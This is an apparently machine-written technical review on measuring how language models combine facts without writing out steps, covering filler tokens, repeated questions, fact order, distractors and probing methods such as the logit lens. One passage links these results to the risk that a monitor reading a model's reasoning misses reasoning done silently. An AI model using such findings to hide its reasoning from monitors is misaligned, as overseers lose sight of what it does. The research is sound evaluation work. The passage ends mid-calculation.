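Repeating the question can sometimes replace the examples. Greenblatt asked models for sums such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 got 64.7 percent of these sums right with no examples and one copy of the question. Five copies raised that to 84.7 percent, and adding ten examples to the five copies raised it by only one more point, to 85.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with repeats alone than with repeats and examples. Greenblatt doesn't know why repeats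 have this effect. The sums are easier than two-hop questions in one respect, because the model can recall each number independently.

The choice of examples can also affect the score. If the examples share templates with the test questions, the model can learn what kind of answer to expect. Greenblatt's easier two-hop set used different examples as well as different questions, so Gemini's lower score on it is hard to interpret. Running the same test with two sets of examples would show how much the score depends on the choice.

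### Greenblatt's tests with repeats and filler

Greenblatt repeats a problem by printing it several times in a row, with a label such as "Problem (repeat 2)" before each extra copy. To add filler tokens, Greenblatt prints the problem once, followed by the numbers from 1 to a chosen limit. The prompt includes an explanation that the numbers give the model extra space to process the problem. The same numbers follow every problem, so they contain no information about the answer.

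On the dataset of unrelated facts described earlier, counting to 300 had these effects:

| Model | Hops | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question worked about as well as adding filler. For the Claude models, two-hop scores rose smoothly with more filler or more copies of the question. Greenblatt left Gemini out of that comparison because it returned reasoning much more often at some settings.

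Filler made little difference where Gemini already did well. On questions that required adding two facts, its score rose only from 86.7 to 89 percent. On one harder question, Gemini had to add Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube and name the element with that atomic number. It was right 20 percent of the time without filler and 80 percent with it, but on a whole set of similar questions it scored 36 percent with filler.

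The improvement from filler came from the tokens themselves, not from the explanation in the prompt, which might have led the model to take more care. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested the two separately on 907 mostly easy competition math problems. Opus 4.5 scored 45.2 percent with neither and 51.1 percent with both. It scored 45.8 percent with only the explanation and 50.4 percent with only the filler. Rows of dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well as counting.

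Longer filler can help less than shorter filler. On generated arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.8 percent without filler to 58.7 percent with filler that counted to 100, then fell to 55.5 percent with filler that counted to 1,000. Small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 gained little or nothing from filler.

Baherwani and colleagues found that the best filler depends on the rest of the prompt. They tried 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B, including lists of animals, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers. In four-digit multiplication, the kinds that hurt most without worked examples helped most with five or ten examples, and vice versa. For Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals lowered the score from 90.6 percent to zero because the model stopped following the answer format and produced very long outputs. Finding no gain from one kind of filler therefore shows only that it didn't help with that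 prompt and model.

### Why extra tokens could help

Each filler token gives the model another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the results of earlier ones. The model can therefore retrieve a fact at one position and use it at another, instead of having to finish both lookups within the last few tokens of the prompt.

Filler text adds positions but not layers, so unlike written steps, it can't help a model that identifies the bridge entity in too late a layer to do the second lookup.

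Repeating the question has another advantage. When the model reaches "mother" in the second copy of the "Superstition" sentence, it already has the song's title, which it doesn't have at that point in the first copy.

If the model uses filler in this way, its hidden states at those positions should contain intermediate results, and changing those states should change the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested both predictions on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to give the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, which requires recalling the city and then finding the letter. Filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61 to 70 percent and Kimi's from 69 to 75. In another task, the models had to add two numerical facts, such as two atomic numbers. Filler raised DeepSeek's score there from 21 to 24 percent and Kimi's from 27 to 36.

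Without filler text, up to 16 percent of DeepSeek's attention at the answer position went to the question. Adding filler reduced this direct attention to 3 to 4 percent, while 13 to 18 percent went to the filler, which in turn attended to the question.

They then used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state directly into probabilities over words. In the sums, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second number later, and the total just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable but the total was missing, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. In the last-letter task, the name of the city or element was among the top two decoded words in 67 percent of DeepSeek's correct answers.

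The model might not use a number that can be read from its stored states. To test this, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the states at the filler positions from the first question into the second. With 100 dots of filler, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. For sums of two facts, replacing the states at only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93 percent of the effect of replacing them at all the filler positions.

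This is good evidence that these models use filler to compute in these tasks. It is weaker evidence that they do so for two-hop questions about people and places, because the sums don't chain one fact to another, and finding the last letter of a city's name differs from recalling a second fact about the city.

Filler may also help in ways unrelated to the question. In multiplication without worked examples, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading anything that came before them, accuracy was still 60.7 percent, so that gain can't have come from work on the problem at those positions. The researchers suggest that filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention.

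Testers can check whether filler helps by allowing extra computation on the question, without access to the model's internals, by changing where the filler goes. The model cannot use filler placed before the question to work on it. Brauer and colleagues saw no gain from such filler, and Baherwani and colleagues measured a gain of 1.6 points for Opus 4.5 on multiplication, compared with 8.9 when the filler came after the question. If both placements help equally, the gain probably comes from something other than extra computation on the question.

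### A procedure for testing and reporting

A tester with a set of filtered two-hop questions could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the strongest way of preventing written steps that every model in the comparison allows. Record how often each model writes steps anyway, separately for each prompt.
2. Write each question as a cloze, as a nested question and as two sentences, with at least two bridge descriptions. Use the same descriptions in the single-hop questions.
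3. Run each form with no examples and with two different sets of ten.
4. Run these prompts with no extra text, with five copies of the question, and with filler counting to 100 and to 300. Add a control with the filler before the question.
5. Keep the questions, scoring rule, provider and sampling settings the same throughout.

The main conditions in this list give 72 prompts per question (three forms, two descriptions, three choices of examples and four of extra text). That is feasible when replies are short, and a smaller study could test a random selection of the combinations. Changing one element at a time from a single starting prompt is riskier, because the best filler can depend on whether the prompt includes examples.

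The report should give the score for every prompt, along with the average, the lowest and the highest. It should also say how many questions changed between right and wrong, since two prompts can have equal scores and succeed on different questions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, define a measure of this kind for a task in which models label pairs of sentences. Adapted to right and wrong answers, it is:

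sensitivity = (questions with different results under at least two prompts) / (all questions)

Qwen2.5-7B has a sensitivity of about 17 percent across Shi's two forms, although the scores differ by only 11 points. Sensitivity rises as the tester adds prompts and when the model samples its answers at random. Running one prompt several times shows how much of the variation comes from sampling.

The highest score shows whether the model can combine the facts without written steps under favorable conditions. This matters to someone who relies on a monitor to read the model's reasoning, because the model's ordinary output may provide the same kind of extra tokens as filler. For the same reason, Greenblatt considers the scores with filler more representative of the risk that a monitor misses unwritten reasoning. The average shows how reliably the model combines facts when the tester hasn't searched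 for a good prompt. It matters more to an engineer who has edited a fact in the model and needs the change to carry over to whatever questions users ask.

The highest of 72 scores will be partly luck. A tester can correct for this by choosing the best prompt on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half. Counting a question as correct if any prompt succeeds, as Shi did with two forms, inflates the result faster as prompts are added than picking the single best prompt does. A model with a 5 percent chance of guessing the answer under each prompt, without combining any facts, would get about 40 percent of the questions right at least once in ten independent tries.

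## Supplying the facts in the prompt: order, position and distractors

If the prompt states both facts, the model does not have to recall them, but it still has to find and link them. Its success may depend on which fact comes first, where the facts appear in the prompt and what other statements surround them.

### Reading from left to right

Take three invented facts:

- Dalia works for Bruno.
- Bruno lives in Cork.
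- Emil lives in Riga.

The question is "In which city does Dalia's employer live?" Bruno is the bridge entity, and the fact about Emil is a distractor. In this order, the model reads that Bruno is Dalia's employer before it reads where he lives. When it processes "Cork", it can attend to the first sentence, so the hidden state at "Cork" can already encode that Dalia's employer lives there.

If the prompt instead starts with "Bruno lives in Cork" and ends with "Dalia works for Bruno", the model has no information about Dalia at "Cork", and it can't revise that hidden state later. It can still link the facts at the second "Bruno", by attending back to his city, or when it processes the question. Ordinary text usually introduces a person before adding details, so models have probably seen the order that starts with "Dalia works for Bruno" more often in training.

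The question's position matters for the same reason. If the question comes last, the model processes every fact before it has any information about which ones are needed. Repeating the question and the facts lets the model process the facts again with the question already in context.

### Finding the right pair

Balesni and colleagues tested this with the invented people and cities from their fine-tuning experiments. Each prompt contained one target pair of facts and ten distractor pairs, all about marriages and birthplaces, in random order. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out steps or being fine-tuned on the facts. The researchers suggest that using facts in the prompt is easier than recalling them because attention can reach both facts at once, and the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its feed-forward blocks. However, a model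 that guessed one of the eleven cities at random would be right about 9 percent of the time.

Greenblatt's test of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a much clearer result. For each hop, the prompt included a table with every possible value of that fact, such as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each usable year. Greenblatt put the tables before or after the question, and also tried repeating the question and the tables. With this repetition, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and scored above 75 percent on four-hop questions, without writing out any steps. When models had to recall the facts from memory, every model in the study was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

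The gap is so large because the table task requires only exact string matching. If one table contains "Nikola Tesla: 86" and another contains "86: radon", the model can find "86" next to "Nikola Tesla", look up "86" in the second table and output the text that follows. This requires no knowledge of Tesla or chemistry and would work equally well with nonsense words.

When the model has to recall a fact, Tesla's name must activate an association stored in the model's parameters, because the prompt has no matching string to find. That association may be weak, or stored in too late a layer for the next lookup to use. Facts in the prompt are available to attention in every layer. Opus 4.5's success with tables shows that it can make several dependent lookups before answering. Its difficulty with remembered facts probably comes from retrieving them, or from using a recalled bridge entity in the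 next lookup, and not just from the number of steps.

### How a small model learns to link given facts

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer to see how it learns this kind of matching. Each input listed five chains of the form A→B, B→C. Facts from different chains could alternate, but A→B always came before B→C. The input ended with the first entity of one chain, and the model had to give that chain's last entity. The researchers reassigned the symbols in every input, so memorizing pairs was useless.

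For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to choose among the five possible endings at random. It could tell an ending from a bridge entity because a bridge entity appears twice, once on each side of an arrow. It could not tell which ending belonged to the question. After about 800 steps, its accuracy jumped to 100 percent. The researchers found that the trained model worked as follows:

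1. In the first layer, each entity on the right of an arrow picks up the entity on its left. B now carries a record of A, and C carries a record of B.
2. In the second layer, the final position, which holds A, finds the entity with a record of A and picks up B.
3. In the third layer, the same position uses B to find the entity with a record of B, which is C.

After the first layer, each hop takes one more layer, so following k hops this way takes k + 1 layers. Earlier theoretical work had proposed a mechanism that needs fewer layers for long chains, but the trained model did not learn it. Large models have dozens of layers, which is enough for several hops even at one layer per hop.

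The same researchers tested Llama 2 7B, an older pretrained model, on short passages filled with invented names. One kind of passage stated which genus a species belongs to and which family contains that genus, and the model had to name the family of the species. Adding one distractor chain halved the probability of the right answer. The wrong family became about as likely as the right one, as we would expect if the model was guessing between them. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also struggled with distractors.

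This weakness was easy to train away. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distractor chain each, Llama 2 usually gave the right answer even when the prompt contained five chains. The pretrained model evidently had the capacity for the task but hadn't learned to use it here. Opus 4.5's results on prompts with whole tables of wrong entries show that a much larger, recent model can ignore distractors without such training, at least when the facts are neatly formatted.

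### The order of the facts

Guo and colleagues always put the first fact of a chain first, so their experiment can't show what happens when the order changes. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with logic problems. The prompt listed facts about Alice and rules built from nonsense words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and the model had to write a proof of a conclusion. Each proof needed 4 to 12 rules, and the researchers added 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant ones. They wrote 200 problems for each proof length and presented every problem in five orders.

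They measured each order with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of rules with their order in the proof:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

A tau of 1 means that the rules appear in the order of the proof, and −1 means that they appear in reverse. At 0.5, three quarters of the pairs are in the same order as in the proof. With 12 necessary rules and no distractors, the models produced a correct proof this often:

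| Model | tau = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best when the rules appeared in the order the proof uses them. PaLM got steadily worse as the order got closer to the reverse, but GPT-4-turbo did better with reversed rules than with slightly shuffled ones. Chen and colleagues note that reversed rules suit a proof that works backward from the conclusion.

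The errors suggest that order mattered because models tended to use the rules in the order of the prompt and, when the next rule did not yet apply, often invented a fact that made it apply. Invented facts spoiled 8.5 percent of PaLM's proofs when the rules were in proof order and 30 percent when they were reversed.

Distractors increased the effect of rule order, but the position of the necessary rules in the prompt made almost no difference. For proofs with eight necessary rules and ten distractors, PaLM scored 67 or 68 percent in proof order and 39 or 40 percent in reverse order, whether the necessary rules were at the beginning, middle or end. These prompts were under 300 tokens, so position could still matter in longer ones.

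The researchers also reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems, which lowered GPT-4-turbo's score from 94 to 85 percent and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67 to 52 percent. A random reordering would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers created the new versions partly by searching for orders that made a model fail and using those that left the correct answer unchanged.

More recent GPT models are much less sensitive to order. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of statements about which object is in front of or behind another. Shuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting them, for example by turning "the lamp is in front of the box" into "the box is behind the lamp", had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1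 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

It is less clear whether the same is true of immediate answers. A model that writes out steps can restate the facts in a convenient order before using them, but one that must answer immediately can't, so order could still matter more in a test of latent reasoning.

### Indexing facts by order of mention

Order can also affect how a model locates a fact internally, even when its answers are correct. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, once with a question about Alice and once with a question about Bob. The difference between the two states is a vector that represents the switch from one fact to the other.

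If the model locates facts by name, this vector should depend on the names. If it locates them by their place in the list, the vector should be the same for any names and should reverse when the two sentences trade places. Zhou's design therefore distinguishes three changes to the prompt:

- Exchanging the apple and the pear changes what the facts state but keeps their places.
- A passive paraphrase, "The apple is eaten by Alice", changes the wording but neither the facts nor their order.
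- Reversing the sentences changes the order but not the facts.

If models index facts by order of mention, only the third change should reverse the vector. Zhou compared vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With new names, the average cosine was 0.93 in Qwen, 0.88 in Gemma and 0.92 in Llama. With the sentences reversed, it was −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85.

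Further controls showed that the models count facts rather than names or tokens. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 percent of cases with such lists, the hidden state was closer to the typical state for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place. Zhou also added filler to change each fact's distance from the question. The vector still led mainly to the fact with the right place in the list, and much less often to the one at the expected distance in tokens.

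Zhou then changed the hidden states to test whether the answers would change to match. Zhou took the vector for moving from the first fact to the second from one set of lists, and added it while the model was answering a question about the first fact in a new list with different names and foods. If the vector encodes only position, the model should answer with the second food in the new list. Across all moves between positions in lists of four facts, Qwen gave the predicted answer 84 percent of the time, Gemma 54 percent and Llama 36 percent. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced the predicted answer.

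A second intervention replaced the whole hidden state at the end of the prompt with one from a prompt that had a different list and asked about a fact in a different position. Qwen then answered with the fact at that position in the original list 81 percent of the time, Gemma 72 percent and Llama 51 percent. The models rarely gave the complete answer from the other list. At this stage, the state mostly indicated the fact's position rather than its content.

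In a separate set of tests on Qwen, the success rate of the added vector fell from 76 percent to 34 percent when the list grew from four facts to eight. The first fact was the easiest to reach. The vectors for later positions lay closer together, which would make them easier to confuse.

These experiments use questions about single facts, and Zhou names multi-step reasoning as a next step. To answer a two-hop question, a model might have to locate one fact by its position in the list, read the bridge entity and then locate a second fact. If so, when both facts are in the crowded part of the list, the model could make an error in locating either one, but nobody has shown that two-hop failures arise this way.

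Models can also solve problems even when their hidden states vary with the order of presentation, as *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports. A stable score after shuffling therefore shows that the answers are robust to reordering, but not that the model ignores order internally.

### Position and distance in longer prompts

In longer prompts, models often use information at the beginning or end better than information in the middle. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, examined what this does to multi-hop questions. They placed the necessary documents at set positions among 20, sometimes side by side and sometimes with distractors between them. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on two-hop questions from two datasets was as follows:

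| Positions of the two documents | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 76.7% | 56.2% |
| 10 and 11 | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| 19 and 20 | 73.9% | 52.7% |
| 1 and 5 | 73.8% | 53.8% |
| 10 and 15 | 70.2% | 38.2% |

On MuSiQue, moving both documents from the start to the middle lowered scores by 15 points, while separating them lowered scores by only two or three. A smaller model, MPT-7B, lost 10 points on HotpotQA when the second document moved from position 2 to position 5. But that move also takes the document away from the start, so the distance between the documents may not be the cause. Asking GPT-3.5-turbo to reason in writing raised its MuSiQue scores, but the difference between the start and the middle remained about 14 points.

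*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) separated position from distance by keeping both documents in the same region of the prompt and varying the gap between them. Gaps of one to five documents changed accuracy by only about 3 points either way, whereas the region itself had a strong effect. The paper describes a "Weakest Link Effect", in which the fact that the model is least likely to recognize limits its chance of answering:

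chance of a right answer ≤ the smaller of the two chances of recognizing a fact

If a model recognizes the first fact 95 percent of the time but the second only 60 percent, it can't answer more than 60 percent of the questions by combining them. Putting the first fact in a better position won't raise that limit. The pattern persisted in a model with 32 billion parameters.

In *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025), however, accuracy generally fell as the necessary documents moved further apart, for both Qwen2.5 7B and the older Flan-T5 XL. Fine-tuned models were less affected. Moving documents apart can also put one of them in a worse position, which may partly explain why the results disagree.

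In real documents, similarity of content may matter more than physical distance. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) analyzed 186 questions that required evidence from different pages of the same document. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the number of pages between the pieces of evidence (correlation −0.06), but it tended to be lower when the pages differed more in content (−0.26). Questions that drew on two separate documents were easier, with 76 percent accuracy compared with 61 percent.

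The size of the position effect also depends on how much text the model receives. *Attention Basin* (2025) compared simple ways of ordering five retrieved documents for multi-hop questions, and average accuracy on one dataset varied only between 42.6 and 43.6 percent. With five documents, no fact is very far from the start or end of the text.

Newer models still show position effects on some tasks. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many instances with different labels to process together and changed where the majority label appeared. Every model, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 26B, had a gap of at least 40 points between its best and worst arrangements. More than half of the models in one comparison did worst when the majority label was in the middle. This task doesn't require linking one fact to another, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about two-hop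 questions. Still, testers can't assume that a 2026 model uses every part of a prompt equally well.

### Controls for a test with supplied facts

Invented entities keep the model from using what it remembers. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly answered 41 percent of the HotpotQA questions without seeing any documents, so a right answer on that dataset may come from memory rather than the prompt. Putting the invented facts in the prompt also avoids the problems of teaching them by fine-tuning. Possible answers should begin with different tokens, as they did in Zhou's experiments, so that the first token shows which one the model chose.

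Distractors need to resemble the facts the model must find. If the prompt contains only one city, for example, a model can answer "In which city does Dalia's employer live?" without identifying her employer. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) creates distractors by replacing the entities in a true chain with others of the same type, such as one author with another.

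*CRiT-QA* (2026) goes further and builds a separate distractor chain for each hop, which follows the correct chain until that hop and then departs from it. A tester could do something similar with the facts about Dalia:

| Added facts | Wrong answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Dalia rents from Petra. Petra lives in Oslo. | Oslo | The model followed the wrong relation from Dalia |
| Bruno was born in Turin. | Turin | The model found Bruno but used the wrong fact about him |
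| Emil works for Greta. Greta lives in Riga. | Riga | The model followed another person's chain |

Each question should appear with its two linked facts in both orders, in the same two positions. A random shuffle alone mixes the effect of order with that of position. Testing every arrangement is rarely practical, since two documents among 20 can occupy 190 pairs of positions, before counting their order. Baker and colleagues tested nine of these pairs. A smaller design could place the linked facts near the beginning, middle or end of the prompt, close together or further apart, and in either order, which gives 12 prompts per question.

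Adding distractors or lengthening them widens the gap between the facts. Varying these separately shows whether the model is sensitive to the number of intervening facts or to the number of tokens. As with changes of wording, the tester should also ask both single-hop questions with every arrangement, in case the model can't find Bruno's city when that fact is in the middle.

As with different wordings, similar scores can hide changes on individual questions. When *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* added distractors, 14.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6 percent went from wrong to right. Accuracy barely moved, although the result changed on more than a quarter of the questions. The same paper therefore also reports robust correctness, which counts a question only if the model answers both versions correctly:

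robust correctness = (questions answered correctly in both versions) / (all questions)

Suppose a model scores 70 percent on each of two versions of a test. Its robust correctness is also 70 percent if it answers the same questions correctly both times, but only 55 percent if it answers just 55 percent of the questions correctly on both versions.

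## Looking for the intermediate answer inside the model

Even a robust score doesn't show how a model reached its answers, but researchers with access to the hidden states can look for the intermediate answer directly. If a model completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by combining two facts, information about Stevie Wonder should be readable in some hidden state, and changing that information should change the answer. These two predictions need separate tests, because a name can be readable in a hidden state without affecting what the model writes.

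### Reading a hidden state

A model normally converts only its final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. With the logit lens, a researcher applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

logit lens at layer l = softmax(norm(x_l) W)

Here x_l is the hidden state after layer l, W is the model's output matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before using W. If "Stevie" gets a high probability at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", the state contains information that favors the name. The method requires no training and works on any open model.

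Its main weakness is that W fits the last layer. Earlier layers may represent the same information in another form, and the logit lens then returns unrelated words. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how a small change to a hidden state would affect the final-layer states at the same position and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J_l, which translates from layer l to the last layer:

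Jacobian lens at layer l = softmax(norm(x_l J_l) W)

The result is a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later, across many contexts. The list is still mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

The choice of lens can change the conclusion. *MicroLens* (2026) compared the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, using 25 US examples of the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the name of the city, the state was among the top five words from about layer 7 with the Jacobian lens, but only from layer 22 with the logit lens. A researcher using only the logit lens would place the first hop about 15 layers later. In DeepSeek V3, however, Brauer and colleagues found the numbers they were looking for at the same layers and positions with both lenses.

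Both lenses return single tokens, which can be ambiguous. "Stevie" also begins "Stevie Nicks", and "United" could begin "United States" or "United Kingdom".

Patchscopes can return whole names because the model generates text describing the hidden state. The researcher saves a hidden state from the two-hop question and prepares a second prompt with a few descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", followed by a placeholder. While the model processes the second prompt, the researcher replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one. If the model then describes Stevie Wonder, the saved state probably encoded him.

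That conclusion is uncertain because the inserted state passes through more layers before the model writes anything. The state might encode only "the singer of 'Superstition'", and the model might identify him while processing the second prompt. States from early layers can also produce random text, which often mentions common countries or cities and can match the expected entity by accident.

A trained probe is a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from a hidden state. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on single-hop questions to predict the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the end of the head entity's name. They then applied the probes to two-hop questions to check for the bridge entity. They also used a tuned lens, which adds a learned correction to each layer before the usual conversion into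 words. The correction is trained to make the output resemble the model's final prediction, so it needs no labeled answers.

Probes can detect information in a form that the logit lens misses, but they can also memorize answers from their training examples. If those examples include Hailey Bieber and her husband, a probe can learn to output "Justin" whenever it receives a state that encodes her name, whether or not the model has retrieved him. Testing the probe on people who were not in its training examples reduces this risk.

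With any of these methods, a researcher who checks only for the expected bridge entity will miss cases where the model retrieved a different one. Brauer and colleagues therefore tried to decode hidden states without specifying what to look for. They applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtracted the average over many questions, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model to interpret. This recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of cases across two models and four tasks. In one control, they removed the true values from the token list to check that the interpreting model was not guessing them from the task.

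### Changing a hidden state

"Stevie Wonder" may be found in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information to find the answer. Activation patching can test whether it does. The researcher runs the model on "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is", saves the hidden state at the end of the title, and inserts it at the same place in the sentence about "Superstition". If the model now names Michael Jackson's mother, the inserted state carried information that determined the answer.

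A more targeted version changes only the part of a hidden state that represents one concept. *MicroLens* did this with the question about Dallas. "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" in layer 21 and at the last token in layer 25, where it was the top word in the Jacobian lens. Replacing the direction for Texas with the one for California at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, but the same replacement at the last token did not change the answer.

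The unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored every copy of Texas at the last token. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) used repeated patching to find the smallest sets of layers that were enough to recall a fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the entity "Angela Merkel", two different sets worked equally well. When a model has such alternatives, disabling one may have no visible effect.

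Inserting a foreign state can also change the answer simply by disrupting the computation. Brauer and colleagues tested this on systems of equations by copying the states at the filler positions from one problem into another. The model's answer changed in 34.7 percent of 409 pairs, but it became the answer to the problem that supplied the states in only 6.4 percent of pairs. Most of the changes therefore showed only that the filler positions affected the answer, not that the model had used the copied value.

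The most convincing result is a specific new answer that follows from the substituted bridge entity, as Sacramento follows from California. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports such answers in models that process images as well as text. One question showed a national flag and asked for the administrative division containing the country's capital. In tests on 40 multi-hop questions, changing only the representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and changing the representation of the capital as well gave better control over the answer.

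### Testing each hop in LLaMA-2

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues combined reading and intervention in a much larger test. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 two-hop prompts covering 52 relation pairs, and each prompt has a matching single-hop prompt about the bridge entity. They tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which are now several generations old. They kept questions with possible shortcuts and did not require the model to answer correctly, because they wanted to detect a two-hop pathway even when another pathway determined the output.

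For the first hop, they measured how strongly the bridge description brought the bridge entity to the surface. The entity recall score uses the logit lens at the last token of the description:

entity recall at layer l = log of the probability of "Stevie" in softmax(norm(x_l) W)

They compared this score between the original prompt and a version whose description no longer referred to Stevie Wonder. Entity substitution changed "the singer of 'Superstition'" to "the singer of 'Thriller'", and relation substitution changed it to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They counted the first hop as successful if the original prompt scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

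The test can count a success even when the name has a low probability. For example, a score of −6 for the original prompt and −9 for the altered one is a success, although −6 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.25 percent.

The two substitutions rule out different explanations. With entity substitution, recall could rise just because the title "Superstition" is associated with Stevie Wonder, even if the word "singer" has no effect. Relation substitution keeps the title, so the association alone can't explain a rise. However, some of its replacement phrases are strange, such as "the country where [an anthem] is blacklisted", and the unusual wording may affect recall. In the 7B model, entity substitution had the higher success rate, as expected if association explained part of the effect. In the 70B model, the two rates were almost equal.

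Yang and colleagues also checked that the recall score measures something relevant to the model's output. They added a comma after the description, where the name could naturally follow, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". In most middle and late layers of the 7B model, changing the hidden state to increase the score tended to make the model more likely to write "Stevie" after the comma.

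For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder would make the model complete the two-hop prompt more as it completes "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let p1 be the model's probabilities for the next token after this single-hop prompt, and p2 its probabilities after the two-hop prompt. The consistency score is:

consistency = ½ Σ p1 log p2 + ½ Σ p2 log p1

The sums run over every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score means more similar predictions. Because the score compares predictions with each other, it works even if the model gives the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother. As a check, Yang and colleagues put "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder" before the two-hop prompt, and the consistency score rose.

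The score rises with the model's confidence as well as with the similarity between the two predictions. Suppose the single-hop prompt gives "Lula" an 80 percent probability and one other name 20 percent. If the two-hop prompt gives the same probabilities, the score is −0.50. If it instead gives "Lula" 90 percent, the predictions are less alike, but the score rises to −0.45.

The gradient test connects the two measures. The gradient of the recall score, written ∇recall, is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the score fastest. The researchers moved the state in this direction by an amount α:

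new state = x_l + α ∇recall(x_l)

They then calculated whether consistency would start to rise or fall as α increased from zero, and counted a rise as a success for the second hop. A rise means that the direction that most increases recall also increases consistency at least a little. A model with random parameters succeeded about half the time, as expected by chance.

The highest success rates in any layer were:

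| Test | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, relation substitution | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The evidence for the first hop got stronger with model size, but the evidence for the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggested this could explain why the compositionality gap hadn't shrunk in the older GPT-3 models. Since the gap has shrunk in newer models, the lack of growth in second-hop evidence is best read as a finding about LLaMA-2.

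These rates are also easy to overestimate, because the test succeeds half the time even when there is no real effect. If prompts with a second hop always passed and all others passed half the time by chance, a rate of 64 percent would mean that only 28 percent of prompts had a second hop (28 percent plus half of the remaining 72). The test also records only the direction of an effect, so a negligible increase in consistency counts as much as a large one.

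### Do the two hops occur together?

A two-hop pathway needs both links in the same prompt, so Yang and colleagues measured the share of prompts that passed both tests at the same layer. For the 7B model, this share peaked at 46 percent with entity substitution and 38 percent with relation substitution. They compared both figures with a chance level of 25 percent, which treats each test as a coin flip.

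That baseline assumes that each hop succeeds only half the time, which the separate tests had already contradicted. If 71 percent of prompts pass the first test, 64 percent pass the second, and the results are unrelated, the expected share that passes both is:

0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45, or 45 percent

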